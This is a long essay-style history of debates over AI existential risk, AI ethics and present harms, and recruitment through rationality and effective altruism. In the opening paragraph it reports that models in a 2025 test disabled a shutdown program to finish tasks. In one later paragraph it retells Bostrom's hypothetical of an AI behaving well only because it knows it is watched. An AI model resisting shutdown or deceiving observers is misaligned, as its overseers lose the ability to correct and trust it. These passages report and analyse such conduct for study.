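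LeCun also objected that nobody had built an autonomous machine that could think of new strategies in the real world, and that without even the beginnings of a design, the debate was like one about the sex of angels. Companies have since built AI agents, and some researchers have been able to test whether AI models resist being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, gave language models simple problems to solve and warned them that the computer was about to shut down. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown program so that they could finish. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that models complied when the instructions made it clear that shutdown took priority over the task. LeCun can fairly point out that a simple safeguard worked, and Russell can fairly reply that somebody first had to discover that the safeguard was missing.

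### Correcting faults as they appear

By the end of the exchange, LeCun and Russell agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every effect of a goal and that people must be able to change it when something goes wrong. He thought this would be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can alter a machine's goals directly, while parents and governments can only teach and punish. But he did not accept that designers might accidentally build something both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. He pointed out that early jet airliners had lost their wings and that engineers had fixed the problem.

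LeCun gave his own employer as an example. Facebook had once tried to maximise clicks, and stopped when it saw the bad effects. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had given the wrong goal to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because the company had noticed the problem and corrected it. Both readings are fair. Facebook corrected the problem after it had caused harm, which people can accept from a website but not from a machine that could do irreversible damage.

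Russell also mentioned fossil fuel companies, which people created to make a profit, not to change the climate. The companies had foreseen global warming decades earlier and had still defeated most attempts to restrain them. This is a serious counterexample to LeCun's claim that an existential threat would have to be designed deliberately, at least for readers who think climate change is an existential threat.

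Pinker had made the general argument about engineering in 2018. He thought the paperclip story was self-refuting because it required people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine would also have to be brilliant at rearranging atoms but unable to work out what its makers meant, though he considered understanding a request in context to be part of intelligence. He expected engineers to develop AI gradually and adjust it as they went, and he advised against building any computer that was both all-powerful and tamper-proof.

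He was largely right about understanding. Language models are good at working out what people mean, and one asked how to kill the light will not suggest shooting it. But a machine can understand a wish without acting on it. Alexander made this point about Facebook in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). The company "knows" that people value meaningful friendships away from their screens, because all its employees do, but it has no incentive to use the knowledge.

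In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used a hypothetical story to explain why testing might fail to show whether an AI is safe. For decades, driverless trucks crash and military drones shoot the wrong people, and investigators find each time that the system was not intelligent enough to judge the situation. Engineers build more intelligent systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Then a system becomes intelligent enough to behave well because it knows that people are watching, and they wrongly trust it because of their past experience. Bostrom had no evidence that this would happen, but his story shows that a long record of successful corrections can't by itself establish that more intelligent systems will be safe, because the record comes from systems that couldn't hide their faults.

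In his summary of the exchange, Bengio suggested that a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell, given what was at stake. None of the three had used this figure, but it is a good description of a disagreement in which each side thought the other was answering a different question.

### Arguments about the believers

Some sceptics were as interested in who believed in the danger as in whether it was real. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk to web developers in Zagreb, Ceglowski asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO is coming. Even if the visitors have an answer to every objection, he argued, someone who steps back and looks at the robes, the beads and the remote compound will still conclude that they belong to a cult.

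Ceglowski thought that, from the outside, the fear of AI looked like a religion, with an all-powerful being, a promise of immortality, an urgent mission and a need for money. He thought it also encouraged powerful people to believe that they alone could save the world. Bostrom had listed six abilities that an AI would need to take over, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and Ceglowski thought that believers in Silicon Valley were working through the list themselves. He called this "AI cosplay" and gave Sam Altman as his favourite example.

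Ceglowski also made arguments about AI itself, some of them as jokes. He argued that a machine much cleverer than people might not be able to manipulate them, just as Stephen Hawking couldn't have persuaded his cat to get into a carrier, however well he understood cats. He also argued that intelligence needn't bring ambition, since his most brilliant roommate had spent his time playing *World of Warcraft*. He thought that complex minds would have complex motives and that a paperclip machine would probably write poems about paperclips. This contradicts Pinker and LeCun, who believed that a machine of any intelligence would keep whatever goals its designers had chosen. Ceglowski also said that programmers who can't even build a secure webcam had no hope of writing a flawless moral code for a machine that rewrites itself. That argument helps the other side, because MIRI agreed about the difficulty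 and Soares had used security holes in software as a reason to start early.

Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with a story Elon Musk liked to tell about an AI that covers the whole earth with strawberry fields after being told to pick strawberries. Chiang thought the AI sounded like a technology company, which grows as fast as it can and destroys its competitors without questioning whether its goal is a good idea. He called the ability to question oneself "insight", and noted that corporations lack it even though the people inside them have it. He thought the billionaires who feared AI were sincere, and that they had imagined "a devil in their own image". If the warnings were a trick to distract people from the power of Google and Facebook, he reasoned, Mark Zuckerberg would have been giving the loudest ones. Instead, Zuckerberg was quarrelling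 publicly with Musk because he thought the danger was exaggerated.

Alexander replied that a resemblance proves nothing. People might call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but astronomers don't conclude that black holes are imaginary. As a psychiatrist, he had seen amateur therapists explain away a patient's fears as projection and then learn that the fears were true. He argued that anyone can explain away any belief this way. Hollywood actors often talk about global warming, and Hollywood has behaved badly, but that isn't evidence about the climate. Alexander also thought Chiang had the history wrong, because the theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and technology billionaires took it up later.

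He was right about the logic but only partly right about the history, since Peter Thiel was already one of the field's main funders before 2012. His essay also gave no reasons for thinking that AI was dangerous, and a reader complained about this in the comments. Several others thought he had misread Chiang's essay, which they took to be mainly about capitalism. Chiang's comparison is good as a point about capitalism, and Russell used almost the same comparison two years later to support the opposite conclusion about AI. If society can't make corporations serve the public, that gives us little reason to expect it to succeed with more capable machines.

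Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined the motives on the other side in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He judged that most scepticism about superintelligence was honest, but worried that AI companies might use it to avoid regulation. Tobacco firms had done so for decades by spreading doubt about whether smoking caused cancer, and the fossil fuel and chemical industries had used similar methods. AI companies could have the same financial motive, and Baum thought such a campaign would probably succeed, because the subject is uncertain and companies could find plenty of real sceptics to quote. He was describing a possibility, not accusing anyone, and his analysis doesn't show that the sceptics were wrong, just as Chiang's doesn't show that the believers were. But it suggests listening carefully when a company's chief scientist offers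 reassurance, as both Ng and LeCun did.

### Disbelief in Montreal

David Krueger, now a professor of AI, described what it was like to be in the minority of AI researchers who feared superintelligence in *Diary of a "Doomer"*, a memoir published in instalments in 2026. After taking an online course by Geoffrey Hinton in 2012, he decided that human-level AI might be a couple of decades away instead of a century. The next year he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, where Bengio, one of his supervisors, led one of the few large groups working on deep learning. Krueger expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. He found that most hadn't really thought about it. When a colleague asked over drinks what would happen after AI surpassed people, Krueger answered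 that it would probably "eat the earth", and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

Bostrom's book made the subject harder to avoid. Krueger recalls that nearly all the researchers he knew were annoyed by the press coverage, which they thought ignorant. Bengio blamed concern about superintelligence on people reading too much science fiction. He played down the concern on Radio-Canada, then sent the interview to the group's mailing list with an article that criticised FLI's open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely", and that he found the letter's research plan too calm. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. From those weeks, Krueger best remembers Bengio's argument that whales have bigger brains than people and aren't superintelligent.

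According to Krueger, Bengio changed his mind fairly soon and came to think that the concern was valid and that a few people should work on it, although other problems were more urgent. This fits what Bengio wrote in the 2019 exchange with LeCun. He thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues" and liked Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about their goals, but he distanced himself from talk of the Terminator. He was at least as worried that a greedy person or company might misuse the power that AI would bring. He had gone much further by the *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where he argued that AI was an existential threat and LeCun argued that it wasn't.

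Around 2016, Krueger noticed that other researchers had stopped mocking him. If he told someone at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. When he asked whether they were worried too, they said they didn't really think about it. He felt that they were treating him like a member of a cult, politely changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

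This is Krueger's recollection alone, written about ten years later, and he now campaigns against the development of superintelligence. He quotes his own side of the mailing-list dispute at length but only fragments of Bengio's, so readers can't judge how good the replies were. Other people in the field were less settled than the colleagues he describes. In *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?*, Rahtz (2017), then a student in Zurich, wrote that he had entered AI two years earlier feeling only excitement, and that warnings from economists, philosophers and journalists had since left him with "a persistent sense of unease". Krueger also remembers that by 2016 more people were complaining that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

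## The view that present harms deserved the attention

The complaint that Krueger remembers reached a wide public in June 2016, when the New York Times published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* by Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of data systems at Microsoft Research. Crawford wrote that warnings from people such as Musk and Bostrom had drawn millions of dollars and inspired many conferences, while engineers were building sexism and racism into software that already affected people at work and in court. She ended by saying that the loudest voices in the debate belonged to affluent white men. The biggest threat to them, she wrote, was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", but people who already faced bias were in danger now.

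### The case made in 2016

That October, Crawford made the argument to scientists in *Nature*, with Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) pointed out that doctors, banks, employers and courts were already using AI, and that nobody had an agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people. They thought machines need not make worse decisions than people, but they cited evidence that the harm fell mostly on groups that were already disadvantaged. The news organisation ProPublica had found that risk scores used by American judges wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders almost twice as often as white defendants. In Chicago, where software listed people who were likely to be involved in a shooting, a study found that the police were more likely to target the people on the list, but that crime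 did not fall.

Crawford and Calo thought the usual responses were inadequate. Companies tended to fix faults only after a public complaint, as Google did in 2015 when its software labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Designers who tried to build technology around people's values usually assumed that it should be built. Thought experiments about superintelligence, or about whom a self-driving car should hit, left out more ordinary questions, such as whether the money for self-driving cars would be better spent on public transport.

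They wanted researchers to study the institutions around a system as well as its code. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases, but it advised doctors to send home patients with asthma, which makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records as needing further care. To understand the error, someone had to know how the hospital worked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described this kind of accident four months earlier, which suggests that the two groups' interests were closer than their arguments implied.

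In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo (2017) shared the sceptics' doubts that superintelligence was coming, but his main objection to the talk about it was that policymakers might neglect more immediate problems and funders might invest less in studying them. He borrowed a phrase from the information scientist Solon Barocas, who feared an "AI Policy Winter". Calo accepted that even a remote chance of extinction deserved some thought, but he considered it difficult to say how much.

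### *Gender Shades*

The best-known evidence of present harm came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a test of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, at Microsoft Research, suspected that companies' accuracy figures hid large differences between groups. They found that about 80 per cent of the people in one standard collection of test photographs had lighter skin, as did 86 per cent in another.

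They therefore made their own collection, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point medical scale. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the percentage of people in each group that the software misclassified.

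| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

A company could have used the bottom row to advertise its product as right about nine times in ten. To test whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained the results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women.

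The test measured how often software guessed people's sex wrongly, which is a different task from identifying a suspect, and it didn't measure the harm those errors caused. But American police already had at least 117 million people in their face recognition networks. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

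Raji and Buolamwini found in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group. This suggests that public criticism made a difference, and that the whole industry had not simply improved. It is good evidence for part of Crawford and Calo's case, since two researchers with a modest collection of photographs had found a real fault and got companies to reduce it, whereas nobody could run a comparable test on a superintelligence.

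### A separate community

Researchers had worried about biased software for years before 2016. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, trace the recent work to data-mining specialists and say that ProPublica's investigation and legal arguments about discrimination brought in many more people. They gathered at a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which became a separate conference, now called FAccT. Buolamwini and Gebru presented their results at its first meeting in February 2018. A conference on AI, ethics and society also began that year.

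New organizations presented the field's concerns to the public. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016, and in 2017 Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who was then at Google, founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. Lawyers, sociologists and historians were much more prominent in this community than in AI safety.

Its researchers also found mathematical problems of their own, one of which explains why people could disagree about ProPublica's result. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 40 out of 100 in another. A program flags three-quarters of the future offenders in each group, and in each group three-quarters of the people it flags reoffend. By these two measures it treats the groups equally. But it wrongly flags 15 of the 40 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 37.5 per cent, and only 10 of 60 in the second, or about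 17 per cent. In 2016 researchers proved that no realistic scoring system can be fair by all such measures when the groups reoffend at different rates, so someone has to make a moral judgement about which kind of unfairness is worse.

Andrus and colleagues describe fairness researchers and AI safety researchers as worried about different dangers. Fairness researchers worked on inequality caused by particular programs and imperfect data, while safety researchers worked on the risk of extinction, in terms so general that machine learning was only one tool among others. People in the two fields therefore had few occasions to read each other's work, even when they weren't arguing.

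### The distraction argument

Calo's version of the argument is the easiest to test, because it is about what people could have done instead. It needs four premises:

1. AI systems already in use do serious harm.
2. The attention, money and authority available for dealing with AI are limited.
3. Talk of superintelligence takes a significant share of them away from present harms.
4. That share would do more good if people used it against present harms.

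The evidence for the first premise is strong, and few people in AI safety denied it.

The second is true of a single budget or legislative session, but the total can grow. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that worry about extinction can also strengthen the case for regulating today's AI. They cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased in 2023, and that ethics organisations kept receiving funding. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but he and his colleagues concede some trade-offs. For example, a regulator concerned about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

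The third premise is the weakest, at least for the 2010s. Crawford was right that the warnings had attracted money, but the sums were small (the forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million), and many donors gave because they feared extinction. Nobody has shown that they would otherwise have paid for studies of bias. In January 2017 several foundations and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, to be spent over several years. Policymakers don't seem to have been very distracted either. The White House published a report on AI in the same week as Crawford and Calo's article, after workshops that the two had helped to organise. The report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

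The argument became more popular after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and by then there was more to support it. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by AI researchers in Noema (2023), warned that regulators would neglect surveillance and disinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for four ways this might happen: talk of extinction might increase investment in AI, let technology executives dominate the debate, help companies turn the conversation to the future, or lead politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives in industries such as tobacco have usually gained influence by playing down risks. In 2024 California's governor signed several laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks.

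These are good replies to the claim that politicians ignored present harms, but they don't settle who had the authority to define safety. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concentrated on extreme risks. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recalls that the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, objected there on behalf of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, asking "is that not existential for her?" In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, point out that leading companies' rules for dangerous models mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Of the companies they discuss, only NVIDIA and Cohere include discrimination. People who feared catastrophe had helped decide what official safety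 tests would look for. It is still unclear whether governments and companies would have set up similar tests for bias if nobody had talked about extinction.

The fourth premise depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance is negligible, as Calo believed, almost any money spent on preventing one is wasted. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent could accept everything he wrote about biased software and still want to spend more on reducing the risk from superintelligence. The distraction argument therefore can't replace the argument about whether the danger is real.

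### What readers of alarming headlines think

Some critics also feared that stories about extinction would make the public care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

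Of the four groups of participants, one read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one read about present harms, one read about benefits, and one read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be, and in the third they rated all three.

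Headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

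The one contrary result came from the second experiment, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. A small effect is still possible, but the experiments give no good reason to believe in a large one.

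The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025), concluded that the claim about distraction was simply untrue. That goes too far, because participants could rate both kinds of danger highly, while a foundation or a minister has to choose between them. Crawford and Calo had been writing mainly about researchers, funders and policymakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines right after people read them, not the effects of years of news coverage. Hoes was more careful than some of her readers, and told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

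### Replies and attempts at reconciliation

The most common reply from the safety side was that people could worry about both. The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found the Cambridge centre on existential risk, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why anyone should have to choose, and wanted more attention to the connections between short-term and long-term risks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had taken a similar position in 2016. It listed fairness and privacy as important related problems but left them to other researchers.

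Other replies were less conciliatory. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". This is true, but funders who followed this reasoning would put bias second in every budget until someone had solved the problem of superintelligence. Critics had good reason to doubt that people who ranked the problems this way would care about both, as they offered to.

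In 2018, Seth Baum proposed reconciling the two sides, which he called "presentists" and "futurists". He thought their dispute mattered less than the division between people who built AI because it was intellectually interesting and people who wanted it to benefit society. He argued that both sides needed more AI researchers of the second kind, and that both could gain from better professional norms, technical methods that made any AI more beneficial, and regulation. Baum advised futurists to emphasise present AI in much of their public work, because researchers and officials already cared about it. This was sensible advice for futurists but offered less to presentists, who might wonder whether futurists would remain their allies once superintelligence seemed closer.

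In 2019 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, who ran two research centres at Cambridge, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that it was a mistake to divide present concerns about AI from long-term ones. Present problems could grow as AI became more capable and more widely used, and early decisions about research and regulation could limit people's later options. A company that can't explain why its software refused someone a loan, for example, will probably have trouble explaining the decisions of a more powerful system.

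*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) took the idea further, arguing that even without superintelligence, the social and political effects of present AI could make other existential risks worse. This gives people who care mainly about extinction a reason to work on present harms. But on this argument, the work is valuable partly because of its effect on humanity's survival, and many AI ethics researchers would say that a wrongful arrest matters whether or not it has any such effect.

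### How separate the two fields remain

These proposals did not end the division, and some of the argument became more hostile. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and says that the company fired her. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that much of the AI safety movement's thinking came from eugenics, a claim that makes cooperation hard whether or not it is accurate.

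Most AI safety and AI ethics researchers work separately. In a study of 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. If the fields were the same size and people chose co-authors at random, that figure would be about half. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields.

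*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers wrote much more about injustice, facial recognition and people's ability to challenge a decision. Safety researchers were almost the only ones to write about outsiders who tamper with a system's reward signal, or about systems that improve themselves. Both fields studied unreliable tests, weak regulation and the difficulty of understanding how AI reaches its answers, though often for different reasons. An ethics researcher might want an explanation that helps someone challenge a decision, while a safety researcher might want to inspect a network's internal workings in order to control it.

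The two sets of papers have become more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of this convergence may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write. Their method may also exaggerate the separation, since they took the ethics papers from two specialist conferences and many of the safety papers from a chosen list of laboratories and research groups.

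Silva and Oduro reached a bleaker conclusion from 69,290 papers at ten conferences. Safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to about 1,300 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), overtaking ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and just 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Part of this contrast follows from the study's definitions. A language model assigned each paper to a single category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics. Ethics research also kept growing as safety research expanded. The three ethics conferences in the study published 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025, slightly faster growth than in the collection as a whole.

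Differences in method also separate the fields. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They found broad agreement that studies of how AI affects real people were valuable, but technical researchers tended to value them less and to work less often with people from other disciplines. The survey may understate the divide, because they recruited mostly through a conference that researchers from both fields attend.

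## Whether recruiting through rationality and effective altruism helped or harmed

AI safety and AI ethics attracted different people partly because they recruited in different places. Many people who later worked on AI safety first came across the rationality website LessWrong, the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* or an effective altruism student group. MIRI had deliberately encouraged this because its direct appeals had mostly failed. Supporters think this brought the field unusually able people when hardly anyone else would join, while critics think it produced an insular group that other researchers had good reason to avoid.

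### From direct to indirect outreach

MIRI distinguished direct outreach, which meant telling people about the danger of superintelligence, from indirect outreach, which meant first interesting them in ideas that would make the argument easier to accept, such as effective altruism or better reasoning. Yudkowsky had tried the direct method in the institute's early years. Muehlhauser recalled in MIRI's review of its outreach in 2013 that this had attracted people through their interest in future technology. When Yudkowsky gave them a basic argument, such as the one for the orthogonality thesis, they typically replied with whatever it brought to mind.

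Yudkowsky therefore began writing about reasoning itself. In *Rationality*, a March 2009 essay now hosted on Read the Sequences, he said that "after years of bogging down" he had turned to "creating rationalists". He didn't mind that many of them would probably prefer other causes, because his own would also gain from people others had taught to think clearly. But this would work only if each group could stop talking about its own cause for a while. He had also heard from the incoming president of an unnamed organisation that its message, "This is the best thing you can do", had not worked well. The X-Prize Foundation had done far better with rich donors by offering them a cool thing to do.

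MIRI still ran the Singularity Summit, the annual conference that had introduced thousands of people to its ideas. Singularity University offered to take over the conference, MIRI decided in mid-2012 to negotiate, and they closed the deal that December. MIRI would have kept running the conference if the sale had fallen through, so it gave up most of its direct outreach partly because a buyer had appeared.

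The direct outreach that remained in 2013 was small. By Muehlhauser's estimate, talks about superintelligence at technology companies drew 15 people at Heroku, 20 at Facebook and 40 at Quixey, while others drew 30 at Oxford, 40 at Stanford and 50 at a meeting of effective altruists. MIRI knew of donations that followed the effective altruist meeting, but had no specific evidence that the other talks had done more than keep it in touch with existing supporters. It also invited several major journalists to two of its events, but got no major story. Muehlhauser thought that raising superintelligence with strangers at networking events had produced "negligible value".

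The indirect work looked much more successful. In 2010 Yudkowsky began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long serial in which Harry, raised by a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. MIRI kept him on salary while he wrote it, and gave schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters. The paperback stopped in the middle of chapter 17. Because that chapter had unusually many visitors online, Muehlhauser guessed that 100 to 400 people a month were finishing the paperback and continuing on the website.

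When Muehlhauser saw someone do something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as research or a donation, he usually asked how they had first come across MIRI, its close friends or their work. The most common answer was the Harry Potter story, followed by Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) called the story "a surprisingly effective outreach tool".

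This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Muehlhauser was asking people who had already joined. About 195 people heard the talks in 2013. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of them later did something useful, and that 30 out of 100,000 readers of the story did. The story would then have produced ten times as many useful people, although each listener would have been about 50 times as likely as each reader to become one. The story could still be the better investment, since another thousand readers cost almost nothing. But Muehlhauser's explanation was that writing about reasoning attracted better reasoners, and he couldn't test this without knowing how many readers had done nothing useful. He also had only months of results from the talks, compared with almost four years from the story. He acknowledged that MIRI was still collecting data that might overturn his conclusions.

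In 2014 MIRI planned to publish Yudkowsky's Sequences as a book, partly because the people who had contributed most to its research had read and been influenced by them. But MIRI recruited largely among his readers, so it would probably have noticed this pattern even if the essays had made nobody a better researcher.

### The routes into the field

On LessWrong, newcomers could read free essays, follow arguments about them and find other people who had read them. *Rationality as an EA cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the site "especially effective as a source of AI safety researchers". The site became less central for a time after about 2013, when Yudkowsky was focusing mostly on fiction and Scott Alexander had started his own blog.

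The Center for Applied Rationality, which had taken over MIRI's rationality training, taught reasoning techniques at multi-day workshops. It influenced the field partly through a few well-placed people. Max Tegmark said that four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute had attended its programmes, and that meeting so many talented idealists there had given him confidence in the project. The centre and MIRI also jointly ran programmes for people who might do safety research. MIRI helped pay for SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented school students. Paul Christiano was SPARC's lead organiser in 2014.

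Effective altruism reached people who had never thought about AI. In February 2011 the philosopher William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started the project that became the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It recommended working on problems that were important, solvable and neglected, and AI safety was clearly neglected. Staff from MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality joined people from poverty and animal charities at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, where Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Karnofsky spoke.

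According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, 71 per cent of effective altruists who answered a survey in 2014 supported work on global poverty. Respondents could choose several causes, and 54 per cent chose AI, another existential risk or the far future. By 2019, 22 per cent of respondents said they had switched from another cause to the long-term future or existential risk since joining. This is better evidence for indirect outreach than MIRI had in 2013, because these people favoured another cause when they joined and later changed their minds, but it doesn't show how many of them went on to work on AI.

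Donors came through personal contact as well as reading. Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype, discussed his support for the Singularity Institute in a May 2011 phone call with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication. He said the institute had been the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention, which he considered its most important contribution by far. He put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared the work to looking for a cure for one's own terminal disease. His support is a reason not to dismiss direct outreach, since a warning about AI itself had persuaded one of the field's most important donors.

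Karnofsky asked how anyone could judge the institute's staff, who had few technical credentials. Tallinn answered that he had programmed for most of his life and knew from dealing with the staff that they were very intelligent. This was a reasonable basis for his own decision, but outsiders could check little of it. Karnofsky remained unconvinced and published his critique a year later.

The most detailed attempt to compare these routes was a survey that Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. It covered 217 people, most of them working on humanity's long-term future or interested in doing so. Rose and his colleagues invited people they thought especially promising, and the survey took two or three hours to complete. The median respondent first encountered effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, at age 20. Another person was involved in about a third of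 these introductions, but no individual introduced more than two respondents.

The influences that did well on every measure were 80,000 Hours, its parent organisation the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, FHI, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality did well on only some measures. Respondents gave student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard between 40 and 55 per cent of the credit they gave to all groups. Yudkowsky's writing therefore still mattered, but by the late 2010s a newcomer was at least as likely to get decisive help from a careers website or a student society.

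Respondents also reported harm. They gave negative answers more often about organisations and writings associated with the rationalist community than about others, even though some of these had done them a lot of good overall. Rose warned that the survey mostly recorded success stories. Anyone LessWrong had put off completely would not have been invited, so the survey probably understates the harm. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the organisations they were judging, could see who had given each answer.

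Rethink Priorities' broader *EA Survey 2020* suggests that much depended on the people a newcomer happened to meet. Personal contacts were the influence respondents most often credited with helping them to do good (38.7 per cent) and most often blamed for a negative effect on their involvement (13.2 per cent). They ranked first on both questions partly because almost everyone has personal contacts, while fewer people read any particular book.

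### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, began investigating the AI safety community in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton's technology policy centre. To find out who did AI safety work, they started with the Future Fund, a grant programme financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. They interviewed people in the field and examined its online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

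In a 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. They wrote that the community's recruiting and research methods reinforced each other. They asked readers to imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models to reduce the danger from AI. In the evenings, the student reads research on the same forums that shaped this career choice.

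In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that recruits came mostly from computing, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from physics and philosophy, and that they read the same few books. They posted research without peer review, and others built on it very quickly because they thought the problem was urgent. She found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest". Some effective altruists she had met wore the movement's branded clothing while telling her they didn't really identify with it and just liked the community. She thought people were often looking for somewhere to discuss these ideas without being stigmatised.

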